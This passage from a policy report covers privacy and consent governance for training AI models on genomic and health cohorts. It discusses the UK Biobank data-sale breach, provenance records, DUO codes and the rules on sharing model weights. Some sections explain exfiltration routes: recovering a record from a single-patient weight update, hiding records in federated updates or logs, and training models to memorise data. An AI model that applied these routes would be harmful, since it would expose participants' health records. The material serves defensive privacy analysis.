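The weak point is that users still have to take their results away. If nobody checks the exported files, a user can copy a table of patients, change it a little and label it as results. A well-run environment therefore has an airlock, where staff or software inspect each file before it leaves. Ordinary statistics are manageable to check, because an inspector can see whether a table reports on a group of only two or three people. Model weights are much harder to inspect because they are millions or billions of numbers with no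 obvious meaning, and a dishonest user could deliberately train a model to memorise records. The team should find out the repository's rules on exporting weights before it applies, since it may end up with a model it can use only on the platform.

The platform also can't verify who is using an account. A second login code stops someone who has stolen a password, but not a researcher who gives both the password and the code to a colleague.

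### Sending the training to the data

Federated training leaves the records where they are and moves the model. It is most useful for data that nobody has pooled yet, such as records held by several hospitals. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and returns the updated weights. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the result for the next round.

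Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. A hospital with 6,000 patients returns 0.54 and a hospital with 2,000 patients returns 0.46. The new value is (6,000 × 0.54 + 2,000 × 0.46) ÷ 8,000, or 0.52.

The coordinator never receives a patient's record, but the returned weights can reveal one. In the simplest kind of layer, a training step on a single record changes each weight in proportion to one value in the record multiplied by an error term, and changes the layer's constant in proportion to the error term alone. Anyone who knows these changes can recover the record by dividing each weight's change by the constant's change. Training on thousands of patients at once hides most of this information, but a small clinic's update may still reveal a good deal.

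A technique called secure aggregation reduces the risk. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, so the coordinator can read the sum but not any one hospital's contribution.

Secure aggregation doesn't help much against a dishonest coordinator who writes the training code, because the code could hide patients' records inside the updates, so each hospital has to review the code before running it. A careless coordinator may write code that puts patients' details into an error log and sends the log back with the weights. The finished model can also memorise records, as it could if it were trained on data pooled in one place.

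### The UK Biobank breach

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its participants' data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. UK Biobank reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, with a code in place of each name.

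The listing in the tip-off advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. Analysts matched the data in the screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a colleague's account to export the data, then put them up for sale. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital similarly said of another listing that a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

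The committee could not explain the remaining listing. Its screenshot showed codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital's lead researcher contacted the seller and then reviewed a dataset, but that dataset had gone to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

No sales have been confirmed, which is a safer conclusion than the committee's belief that nobody bought any data. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and could do little to verify them. During the investigation, UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract of real participant data from the Tongji listing, so at least one seller could supply it.

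Since August 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own data files but let researchers export results they had produced. Nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. The committee thinks the people involved altered the tables and then exported them. In March the campaign group medConfidential had already complained of a platform "seemingly without output checking" in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026).

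UK Biobank also knew about the risk of unchecked exports. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it could check exports, but hospital diagnoses stayed on the platform without that protection. It says that checking by hand would have taken more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system, due in 2027. The committee still found that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data.

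The older downloads are a larger problem. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded participants' data. About 1,200 of those projects still had copies in April 2026, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting theirs after their contracts ended. Roughly 200 had exemptions that let them keep downloading. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year, and that no audit could help with files already online.

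Rocher also pointed to a Guardian demonstration that two facts about a participant can be enough to find that person in leaked data. UK Biobank replies that, as far as it knows, nobody has identified a participant without the person's active cooperation. That offers limited reassurance, because a former spouse or employer may know the same facts that a cooperative participant would supply.

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, which the board accepted:

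1. Tell a standing committee of the board about any incident within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of UK Biobank's own security.
4. Review how UK Biobank approves and monitors researchers, and consider tougher sanctions.
5. Create an in-house security team that looks for misuse.
6. Get researchers to delete downloaded copies, and audit whether they have done so.
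7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform, first with manual checks and later with automated ones.
8. Commission research into how easily someone could identify participants, including with new AI models.
9. Have the board reconsider how much risk of data loss it will accept.

### What UK Biobank has done since

UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April at the government's request. It also promised not to release newly linked health records until it could check exports. The board had set up the standing committee by the time the report came out in June.

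In April, UK Biobank told researchers to expect access again in early May, but in a later notice, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), its chief executive planned a staged return from September. Researchers would not be able to download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Institutions would regain access only if they had completed their training and annual reports and had deleted the data from finished projects. This is a good use of the closure, since institutions that ignored reminders for years now have a reason to respond to them.

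UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also made reopening conditional on assurance from outside experts and approval from the public bodies that supply health records. The platform was still shut in mid-September. On 22 October, the chief executive announced that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health data bodies, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), the notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening. New data will not be released until the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

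### The ABCD Study

In the other prominent case, the problem was what the researchers wanted the data for. In January 2026, the New York Times reported that a group of fringe researchers had got around NIH's safeguards and used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study in at least 16 "race science" papers. The NIH-funded study enrolled nearly 12,000 American children aged nine and ten, and collects brain scans, test scores and DNA.

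The group gained access to NIH's data through Bryan Pesta, then a tenured professor at Cleveland State University, who qualified to apply for controlled datasets and published with co-authors who had no comparable position. NIH found that he had broken its terms for using genetic data from another study, of children in Philadelphia, and withdrew his access. The university dismissed him in 2022. Neither step could undo what the group had already done, and some of its members published another paper on ABCD data in 2023.

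A secure environment with a strict airlock might have kept the files away from the co-authors, but an inspector would still have let the papers' results through, because averages and correlations for large groups identify nobody. Only a review of the project's purpose could have stopped the papers, and reviewers are easy to mislead. Someone who plans to rank races by intelligence can describe the project as a study of genes and cognitive ability, which may well fit the dataset's data-use limitation.

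If committees also weighed foreseeable harm, as Hammer Breslow and Smith propose, they could refuse research merely because it is unwelcome. Geneticists have good reasons to study ancestry, such as finding out why some groups have more kidney disease. A reasonable middle course would be for committees to ask for a fuller plan when a proposal combines ancestry with intelligence or behaviour, and then compare the published papers with that plan. UK Biobank already compares publications with the approved project. This check happens only after publication, but it would show committees which applicants to refuse next time.

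### Watching approved users

NIH mostly depends on users to report their own violations, through annual reports and the 24-hour rule. Careless users may do so, but dishonest ones have no reason to. The Government Accountability Office criticised this reliance on self-reporting and urged NIH to monitor users proactively.

UK Biobank used much the same method. Each institution had to declare once a year that only registered people were using the data and that it was following the contract. The platform's supplier also checked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. None of these controls detected the listings. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) argue from this case that oversight has to continue after a repository grants access, and that institutions should answer for what happens to the data later.

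NIH has put more effort into computer security. Since January 2025, approved users of its controlled genomic data have had to keep it on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard that universities complained was costly. In September 2025, NIH added security and operating standards for the repositories that hold controlled data. These measures help against hackers but do little to stop an approved professor from letting friends use the data, because he can do that from a compliant computer.

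Some better checks would cost little. A repository can give each project its own set of participant codes, so that it can trace a leaked file to the project that received it. It can also search code-sharing sites for its own data, audit a random sample of projects each year, and ask former users to prove that they have deleted their copies. A foundation model project should expect more of these checks than most projects, because it holds more people's records.

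### Barring countries

In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. This list of "countries of concern" comes from the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect the same month. The government fears that a hostile state could use Americans' genomes and health records for blackmail, surveillance or the development of weapons.

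The rule prohibits Americans from knowingly giving these countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk human genomic data. "Bulk" means data on more than 100 Americans, even with names removed; for health records the threshold is 10,000. The rule covers companies with at least half their ownership in a listed country and employees who live in one, but a Chinese scientist who lives in Boston generally counts as an American. Federally funded research is exempt. NIH's bar has no such general exemption, so a university may have to refuse a Chinese partner even when the Justice Department would allow the work.

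A commercial model builder usually cannot rely on the exemption. Before it receives Lorraine's genome and thousands of others, it should find out who owns its investors and suppliers and where its remote contractors live.

The UK has left more to the judgement of those who hold the data. After the Xianyu listings, the UK government (2026) promised Parliament new guidance on controlling research data, and in July the Department of Health and Social Care published it as *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance covers how publicly funded holders of genomic data should decide on applications, which security requirements apply and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. It relies on secure environments and the Five Safes, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The Five Safes are a checklist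 for data, projects, people, settings and outputs.

UK Biobank was already using the Five Safes when the data leaked. For "safe settings" it relied on the contract, and for "safe outputs" it reviewed researchers' publications. The guidance will therefore achieve little unless someone outside the organisation tests whether each safeguard works.

A country-based ban like NIH's would have kept out all the hospitals linked to the three listings, which is the best argument for it. But it would also have kept out the Chinese researcher who raised the alarm, if UK Biobank's guess about the sender is right. The ABCD data got out through an American university, and researchers in any country can upload data to GitHub by mistake. UK Biobank's participants agreed to let researchers around the world use their data on equal terms. A ban by country addresses the threat from hostile governments, which may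 be serious, but it is a crude way to prevent ordinary misuse.

### What tighter access costs

When UK Biobank closed its platform, it emailed more than 28,000 researchers and cut off analyses that were still running. Students worried about thesis deadlines, and others about funded milestones. In the Science Media Centre's round-up, John Danesh of Cambridge pointed out that researchers had published more than 18,000 papers from the data, and that restricting access does real but rarely visible harm. He sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, so he is not neutral, but he is right that nobody counts the discoveries a closed platform delays.

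Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, said her field's work isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform. Researchers have to work on the images themselves, and their models can take months to develop and run even on graphics processors. Her complaint applies directly to foundation models. She wants exemptions to continue, but they are one reason so many copies of the data are outside UK Biobank's control. It would be better to put enough processors inside the platform, although the repository or its funder would have to pay for them.

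Poorer institutions could lose or gain from tighter rules. A shared platform saves a small college the cost of a certified computer system, because a researcher needs little more than a laptop and an internet connection. But the platform charges for computing, and training a large model may cost more than the college's entire grant. Wellcome, a British medical charity, has paid for computing credits for UK Biobank researchers, and NIH could do the same for small colleges. Eligibility rules can also be a barrier. Requiring applicants to have a senior post or a record of health research shuts out newcomers, and NIH's country bar shuts out every university in Cuba and Venezuela, regardless of its conduct.

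For a model trained on cohorts like Lorraine's, the repository should keep the pooled data in one secure environment, check every export and allow no downloads. Most builders don't need to see any records, because they can write their code using invented patient records and have the repository's staff run it on the real ones. Rocher recommends this approach, which the British platform OpenSAFELY already uses for NHS records. Builders would lose time whenever their code failed on something odd in the real data, but a lent password would expose far less.

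## Recording where the training data came from

A secure environment can log every time someone opens Lorraine's genome, but the log won't show which form she signed, what the hospital allowed or which models were trained on her data. The team needs a provenance record to answer her if she asks in ten years what became of her genome. The Genesis order calls for provenance tracking but doesn't list what a record about a person should contain.

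### What the record must contain

For data about people, the record needs at least seven entries. Suppose Lorraine's consent form named only heart disease and did not mention for-profit use, so the hospital deposited her genome for heart disease research by non-profit users.

| Entry | Lorraine's record | Who will need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Heart study, third release, with the file's checksum | A team checking whether a later correction affects its copy |
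| Consent form version | The 2008 form, with any spoken promises the hospital knows of | A reviewer, if the plan for the model changes |
| Data-use limitation | Heart disease research, non-profit users | Whoever chooses the records for a training run |
| Permitted users | The approved team, until its agreement ends | The repository, if a copy turns up elsewhere |
| Participant code | The repository's code for her, never her name | The hospital, if she withdraws |
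| Processing steps | Each filter, conversion and merge, with the date and software version | Anyone tracing an error |
| Training runs | Each run that used her data, and each model built on the result | Lorraine, if she asks where her data went |

A checksum is a short string that software computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the string no longer matches.

The record is sensitive too, because anyone who also has the hospital's list of names could use it to look up who took part in which study. The team should keep the entries about individuals inside the secure environment and publish only a summary for each dataset.

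### Following one record into a model

The team first cleans Lorraine's genome file by removing unreliable readings and converting the rest to the format its training software expects. The converted file has a new name and a new checksum, so someone has to record both checksums and the program that made the change. Software can do much of this recording. *SetGo* (Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer, 2026) describes a free tool from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that records files with their checksums, processing steps with their inputs and outputs, and the people or systems responsible. The tool can also link a dataset to the models trained on it.

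Merging datasets is riskier because it can hide the conditions attached to each person's data. In dbGaP, volunteers with the same data-use limitation form a consent group, and each group has its own files, so a user can tell the conditions from the folder. If a team then combines forty cohorts into one table, users can't see that the rows have different limitations unless somebody adds a column for them. Putting a new licence on the merged table doesn't help. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) gives the example of Dolma, a text collection that many people believe is openly licensed because the collection as a whole has an open licence, although the texts in it do not.

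Next, software cuts each genome into stretches, shuffles them together and packs them into large files, from which it draws small batches for training. Each file now mixes data from many people, so the team needs an index that links each stretch to a participant code and a packed file. For 1,000 stretches from each of 500,000 genomes, at 20 bytes per entry, the index would take up 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

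During training, the team logs which packed files each run used and which weights it saved. From then on, the index and the log are the only dependable evidence that Lorraine's data was used.

The chain gets longer when another laboratory fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on data from its own patients. This produces a new model with a new name, whose record has to link to the first model's record. The first team can't make sure that it does.

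In public AI, the record of where data came from is usually lost between the dataset and the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 paths from datasets through models to applications, using Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, and the code site GitHub. Where all three had a declared licence, the type of licence carried over from dataset to model 65.4% of the time, and from model to application 86.4% of the time. The study could cover only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data.

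These were copyright licences on public files. A team that has signed an agreement with NIH has stronger reasons to be careful, but it will probably use much of the same software, which wasn't built to carry a consent condition from one step to the next.

### Conditions that software can read

With forty cohorts, nobody wants to reread forty consent forms before each training run. The Data Use Ontology (DUO), a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, replaces the free text of a data-use limitation with codes. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021), in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, describe 25 terms. The permissions set out the research that a dataset allows, and the modifiers add conditions. These matter most for training:

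| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Permission | General research use, for any research purpose |
| HMB | Permission | Health, medical or biomedical research, but not the study of ancestry |
| DS | Permission | Research on one disease, which a second code names |
| POA | Permission | Research on population origins or ancestry only |
| NPU | Modifier | Non-profit organisations only |
| NCU | Modifier | Non-commercial purposes only |
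| NMDS | Modifier | No general methods research, such as developing algorithms |

If a company wants data for a melanoma study, its request also becomes a set of codes, in this case disease research, melanoma and commercial. The software first checks whether the purpose falls within each dataset's permission. Permissions form a hierarchy, with disease research inside health research and health research inside general research, so the request matches datasets tagged for melanoma, health research or general research, but not one tagged for heart disease. The software then checks the modifiers and drops any dataset limited to non-profit users. An access committee can review the matches or let the software handle part of the decision.

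The European Genome-phenome Archive displays Data Use Ontology (DUO) codes with each dataset and lets researchers search by them, according to its *Data Use Ontology* page. Lawson and colleagues report a test in which DUO could express about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined. They also count more than 200,000 datasets with DUO codes, but 203,900 of these are single samples in a Japanese biobank network that treats each sample as a dataset. The other institutions they list had tagged about 2,500 datasets in total.

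Each code is only as accurate as someone's reading of the consent form. Access committees have disagreed about forms that prohibit "commercial use". Some excluded companies, while others admitted them but ruled out commercial purposes. DUO has a separate code for each reading, but the person choosing the code has to guess which one the volunteers had in mind. Lawson and colleagues concede that people may translate old forms inconsistently. The team should therefore store the form's exact wording next to the code, so that a later reviewer can challenge the choice.

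*Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing* criticises DUO for describing each code in words without stating its permissions and prohibitions in a form that software can reason about. The paper proposes adding them using ODRL, a general language for usage rights. DUO's designers deliberately kept the vocabulary small, because one that covered every combination of conditions would never stop growing. A small vocabulary is probably right for most studies, since a committee can deal with unusual cases.

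A team training a foundation model has a different problem. It has to code its own request, and none of the 25 terms covers training a general model. If the team codes its purpose as general research, it will match only datasets tagged for general research. If it codes the purpose as health research because the first application is medical, the software will also offer datasets that prohibit ancestry research, and nothing will alert anyone when another laboratory adapts the weights to infer ancestry. To prevent that, the finished model needs its own codes, which the team can work out from the records that went into it.

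### Combining records with different conditions

Under the combination rule, a model inherits every condition on every record used to train it, so a record may go into a training set only if its conditions allow everything the team plans to do with the model. How far conditions on data legally bind the weights is still in dispute. But NIH's current bar on sharing generative models with unapproved users rests on a similar idea, and a team that assumes the conditions don't carry over may have to retrain its model.

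Suppose a pool has 500,000 records. Of these, 400,000 are open to general research, 80,000 allow health research only, and 20,000, including Lorraine's, allow only heart disease research by non-profit users. If the team trains on everything, the limits on those 20,000 records, 4 per cent of the pool, apply to the whole model. Only non-profit users may then use it, and only for heart disease research.

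The alternative is to choose the purpose first and filter the records to fit it:

| Planned model | Records it may use | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit heart disease model | 500,000 | 100% |
| Commercial heart disease model | 480,000 | 96% |
| Health model, non-profit or commercial | 480,000 | 96% |
| General model, non-profit or commercial | 400,000 | 80% |

The 80% is the most a commercial general model could use, because consent to "general research use" covers only research. If the company sells the model to the public as an ancestry service, the 400,000 volunteers may not have agreed to that either.

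The separate copy for heart research, which keeps Lorraine's cohort out of the general model, can be the last of three models trained in sequence. The team trains a general model on the 400,000 open records, trains a copy of it further on the 80,000 health records, and then trains a copy of the health model on the 20,000 heart records. It starts with the open records because further training can add conditions on a model's use but can't remove them. The team can still share the general model on the widest terms.

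A tag on each dataset is enough if each source has one set of conditions, but a single study often contains several. Suppose 2,000 of the 80,000 people in the health group ticked a box refusing commercial use. With one tag for the dataset, the hospital must either mark all 80,000 as non-commercial, which cuts a commercial health model to 400,000 records, or ignore 2,000 refusals. If each person has a tag, the company can use 478,000 records and respect every refusal.

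### Which formats record conditions for each person

Most documentation formats are designed to describe whole datasets. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared five that people fill in by hand. The best known is the datasheet, a set of 56 questions about why and how someone made a dataset. The Healthsheet extends it to 83 questions for health data, and Google's Data Card sorts its fields into 15 themes. All five formats help readers judge whether a dataset suits a task, but a training program can't use a prose answer about consent to decide which rows to skip. Heinke and colleagues also surveyed 29 people who make or use health datasets, and respondents listed consent among the details missing from four of the five formats.

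The Genesis Mission is building its own system, in which each scientific field keeps control of its data and registers them with a platform that sets minimum standards for descriptions, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Every dataset, model and computing resource is to have a card. According to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page, a data card covers where a dataset came from, who created it, and how people can access and use it, in a form that software can also read. That would work well for telescope images or simulations, but a cohort's card would also need to point to a table of the conditions on using each participant's data.

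Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to handling individual records. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), version 1.1 can record a dataset's version, its sources, the steps that produced it and a checksum for each file. It can attach this history to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example links each label on an image to the person who wrote it. Conditions on use, written in DUO codes or ODRL, can apply to all or part of a dataset.

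A team could therefore put the three groups of the worked example in one Croissant description, each with its own conditions. For the 2,000 people who refused commercial use, it could split the health group in two or add a column with each person's code. The specification has no example of individual consent, so teams would probably do this in different ways.

The new version of the format can hold a condition, but another program has to read it and refuse to load the data, so MLCommons (2026) is too generous in calling the new version "an active enforcer of data governance". The condition also has to be right. One example in the specification is meant to show a dataset open to general research for non-commercial purposes, but it uses the code for health research, and hospitals will make similar mistakes.

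According to MLCommons, 700,000 datasets have machine-readable descriptions in the Croissant format. A hosting site can generate these from its existing documentation, so a wrong label there would be copied into the description, and software would use it as if it were correct.

### What the audits have found

Licence labels on datasets are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them and had error rates above 50%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets labelled as nearly free to use. Such licences usually require anyone who passes the data on to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets didn't contain it. Of the models trained on datasets that did have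 the required paperwork, only 27.59% kept the notice.

Licences that impose restrictions are the least likely to last from dataset to application. In the larger study, which covered 232,270 paths, 95.1% of permissive licences lasted, compared with less than 7% in every category of licence with real obligations. The widely used language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a permissive label, but of the 21 training datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

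Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering". The term fits only if a dataset's licence ought to bind a model trained on it, which courts have not settled. Permissive licences may last mainly because developers choose them by default, whatever the dataset's terms. The comparison is still discouraging for consent, because a volunteer's condition is a restriction and the public system loses restrictions.

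Recent audits of biomedical data are smaller, and their findings are no better. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed 458 tasks from competitions in which teams train models on medical images. Among the 398 tasks with licensing they could interpret, 16% had no licence they could find, 20% had different licences in different places, and 38% had at least one problem that might breach the licence terms. Organisers gave no information about ethics approval in 35% of the tasks that needed it, and did not report how they had de-identified the data in 40%. Other researchers reuse these images for years after a competition ends, so the gaps carry over into later work.

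*VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical image collections against its own proposed standard, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Old datasets can be expected to do badly on a new standard, and four is a small sample. *The Venus score* applied a different checklist to twelve biomedical datasets and found very little information about consent or de-identification.

These audits looked mainly at data that are public or nearly so. No comparable audit seems to have checked whether data-use limitations carry over when approved users train models on controlled-access cohorts. NIH could run one, because it knows who its approved users are and what they have published.

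### Duplicates, synthetic patients and summary statistics

Suppose Lorraine also joined All of Us in 2019 and gave a much broader consent. Her genome is then in the pool twice, under different codes and different conditions. NCBI, which runs dbGaP, gives a person the same code in every dbGaP study if it knows who they are. The researchers running the studies often can't tell that two records are from the same person, because each team removed names separately.

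Comparing the genomes can reveal the match. *Quickly identifying identical and closely related subjects in large databases* describes a method that compares 10,000 informative positions in the DNA and found all the duplicate pairs among more than 880,000 dbGaP samples in under two hours. The repository should run this check rather than the modelling team, because matching people across studies is close to what data users promise not to do.

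Once the repository finds the pair, each record should keep its own conditions. The All of Us copy can go into a general model because she agreed to that, and the heart study copy stays out. If the team joins the two records into one longer history, the joined record is subject to both sets of conditions. The case is harder if she left the heart study because she objected to AI. Using the All of Us copy may still be lawful, but the hospital and All of Us should ask her whether she meant to rule that out too.

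Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. There seems to be no settled rule on whether they inherit the conditions on the originals. Croissant can record which dataset they came from and which program made them, but its specification doesn't settle whether the conditions carry over. The argument for exempting them is that no synthetic patient is a real person, and that conditions inherited by every generation of data would eventually restrict all data. But a generator can memorise real records. A team could also avoid the conditions on a restricted cohort by publishing 20,000 synthetic records of heart patients in place of the real ones.

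The second argument is stronger for now. A team should give synthetic records the same conditions as the data used to generate them, unless the repository agrees to lift those conditions. A team that wants synthetic records anyone can use can train the generator on the 400,000 open records.

Summary statistics describe a group, for example how common a genetic variant is among people with heart disease. NCBI releases dbGaP's public summary data without restriction, but such statistics carry some privacy risk. In 2008, geneticists showed that someone who already had a person's DNA could sometimes tell from a study's summary statistics whether that person had taken part. NIH then put the statistics under controlled access, and reopened most of them ten years later. A model trained on published statistics need not inherit the cohort's conditions, but the team should still list them as a source.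 Statistics the team calculates itself should stay under the cohort's conditions until the repository clears them for release.

### Whether the record is worth its cost

Documenting a dataset costs almost nothing in storage but a lot in staff time. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete a Healthsheet for one diabetes dataset, even though the study was new and its investigators were still available to answer questions. In a wide search, they found 254 datasets documented in any of the five formats, at most 18 of which held health data. They attribute the low numbers partly to the lack of career or funding rewards for documentation.

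Software can do some of this work. Wilkinson and colleagues tested SetGo on records describing climate, protein, materials and fusion data. All four initially lacked a permanent identifier, a machine-readable licence and a provenance record. They scored 52% to 57% against the FAIR guideline, and 81% to 91% after a scientist supplied the missing information. But SetGo raises the score when a field is completed and can't check whether the answer is true. In the sample session, the scientist answers the provenance question with only the name of a climate dataset and the centre that produced it. An answer that short about Lorraine's cohort would leave out everything that matters to her.

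A complete record also has drawbacks for the team. It creates evidence of mistakes and may reveal that a dataset the team was counting on is unusable, so a manager might prefer not to know. But ignorance has been expensive elsewhere. Anthropic trained models on books from a pirate library that had been circulating under a permissive label. As Jewitt and colleagues recount, a court held that the training was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Copyright isn't consent, and no hospital faces a bill like that over a heart study. Still, the case depended on where the data came from, which a provenance record would show.

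The more ordinary gain is keeping data the team would otherwise have to drop. In the worked example, a commercial health team that can't tell which records are restricted can't safely use any of the 500,000. With provenance recorded, it can use 480,000. Standard codes might also save time on contracts. At a Genesis summit in February, participants named data-sharing agreements among the slowest obstacles to working together and repeatedly asked for templates, according to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026).

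Protein structures and simulations need one good card for each dataset, while human cohorts also need a row for each participant. If the team can't find out which version of the consent form someone in an old study signed, it should enter "unknown" rather than guess, and treat that record as having unclear consent. *Accelerating AI Innovation with Data Governance Principles for Federally Funded Research* argues that universities should pay for repositories and data librarians instead of leaving the work to individual investigators. The government should share that cost for cohorts it wants to pool. If money is short, its priority should be adding each person's conditions before the cohorts are merged, because adding them afterwards means going back to every hospital.

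## Deciding whether the trained model can be shared

Suppose the team trains the general model, then the health model, then the heart model, whose training data includes Lorraine's cohort. A laboratory in another state asks for the weights. The team's provenance record lists the conditions on the data, but whether those conditions also apply to the weights depends on who supplied the data. NIH, UK Biobank and UK LLC, a British platform that links cohort studies to health records, have different rules on this.

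### Three rules on model weights

In March 2025, NIH classified generative models that approved users train on controlled genomic data, including the models' parameters, as data derivatives (NOT-OD-25-081). Data derivatives are subject to the same restrictions as the controlled data they are made from. Approved users may share such a model only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep it after the project closes, but they can apply to renew the project and continue using the model.

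The rule applies however broad the consents were. In the worked example, 400,000 people agreed to general research use, but their genomes are still in controlled-access repositories, so the general model is a data derivative too. The other laboratory would need its own approval, presumably for every cohort in the pool.

The notice also contradicts itself. NIH first warns that "sharing, retaining, or training" generative models on these data may risk disclosing them and "thus, violates" the agreement's ban on passing data on. It later lets approved users continue developing such models if NIH has approved the use. If the risk alone makes training a breach, approval shouldn't cure it, because approval doesn't change how much a model memorises. WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, reads NIH as forbidding training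 without its approval. That is the sensible reading, since NIH would be unlikely to tell people to delete models they were never allowed to train. A team should still state in its application that it will train a generative model, and keep the approval in writing.

The NIH rule also mentions only generative models. A model that writes DNA letter by letter clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a model that only fills in hidden stretches of DNA, or one that predicts heart attack risk from a genome. Until NIH clarifies this, a cautious team would treat any model trained on individual genomes as covered.

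UK Biobank is more permissive. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the model's software and may license it as they like. They also own the weights but must return them to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other approved researchers. They may then give the trained model to outsiders, unless it could do any of these things:

- retrieve copies of participants' records, in whole or in part
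- generate equivalent records, real or synthetic
- otherwise give its users something comparable to working with the records themselves.

If any of these is possible, UK Biobank regards sharing the model as equivalent to handing over the data, which its contract forbids.

Read literally, the second condition would keep almost every generative health model private, even one that had memorised no participant's records. A health-record model that predicts the next event can invent a whole patient record if someone feeds its own predictions back into it. Delphi-2M, a disease model trained on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, does this by design. UK Biobank also leaves the judgement to the researchers, who have an obvious interest in the outcome.

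UK LLC does not allow any AI model to leave its platform. In December 2025 it explained that a model's weights might contain participants' attributes. Researchers could still ask to import a model trained elsewhere at that time, but by May 2026 UK LLC had stopped that too. A team that wants to study these cohorts with a neural network must therefore train it from scratch on the platform. UK LLC expects to relax its policy on imports as people understand the risks better.

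| | NIH | UK Biobank | UK LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models trained on controlled genomic data | Any model trained on participants' records | Any AI model |
| Who may receive the weights | Collaborators who are approved users | Anyone, if the model can't reproduce or stand in for records | Nobody outside the platform |
| Who judges the risk | NIH, once for all models | The research team, for each model | UK LLC, once for all models |
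| Afterwards | The team destroys the model or renews its project | UK Biobank holds the weights | The model stays inside |

If a team pooled data from all three, UK LLC's rule would apply to the trained model. In practice, the team couldn't combine the data, because UK LLC's data can't leave either.

### Whether NIH has replaced its rule

Two months after the notice, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the rule as a pause, adopted because generative models may memorise and leak data. NIH promised guidance and asked for comments by 16 July 2025 on how large the risk is and which techniques might reduce it.

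As of early December 2026, twenty months after the notice, NIH does not seem to have issued that guidance. It updated the consultation's web page, *Comment Form*, in June 2026 without announcing any. The draft policy it published in December 2025 (NIH, 2025) doesn't deal with AI models, so it didn't replace the pause. In the comments NIH collected on that draft, the Broad Institute objected to the delay and urged NIH to finish its AI policy "immediately". A team planning a training run this winter should assume the pause still applies and check for a new notice before it signs anything.

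### How a model gives data away

Training mostly encodes general patterns in a model's weights, such as which diagnoses tend to follow which. But if a record is very unusual or appears many times, the weights can encode the record itself, which is called memorisation. Someone who supplies the beginning of a memorised record may then be able to get the rest from the model, which is called extraction.

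In ordinary language models, memorisation increases with model size, prompt length, training time and the number of times a passage is repeated. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which removing duplicates cut the output of memorised text about tenfold. The repository's search for people who are in the pool twice, as Lorraine may be, would therefore protect their privacy as well as their conditions.

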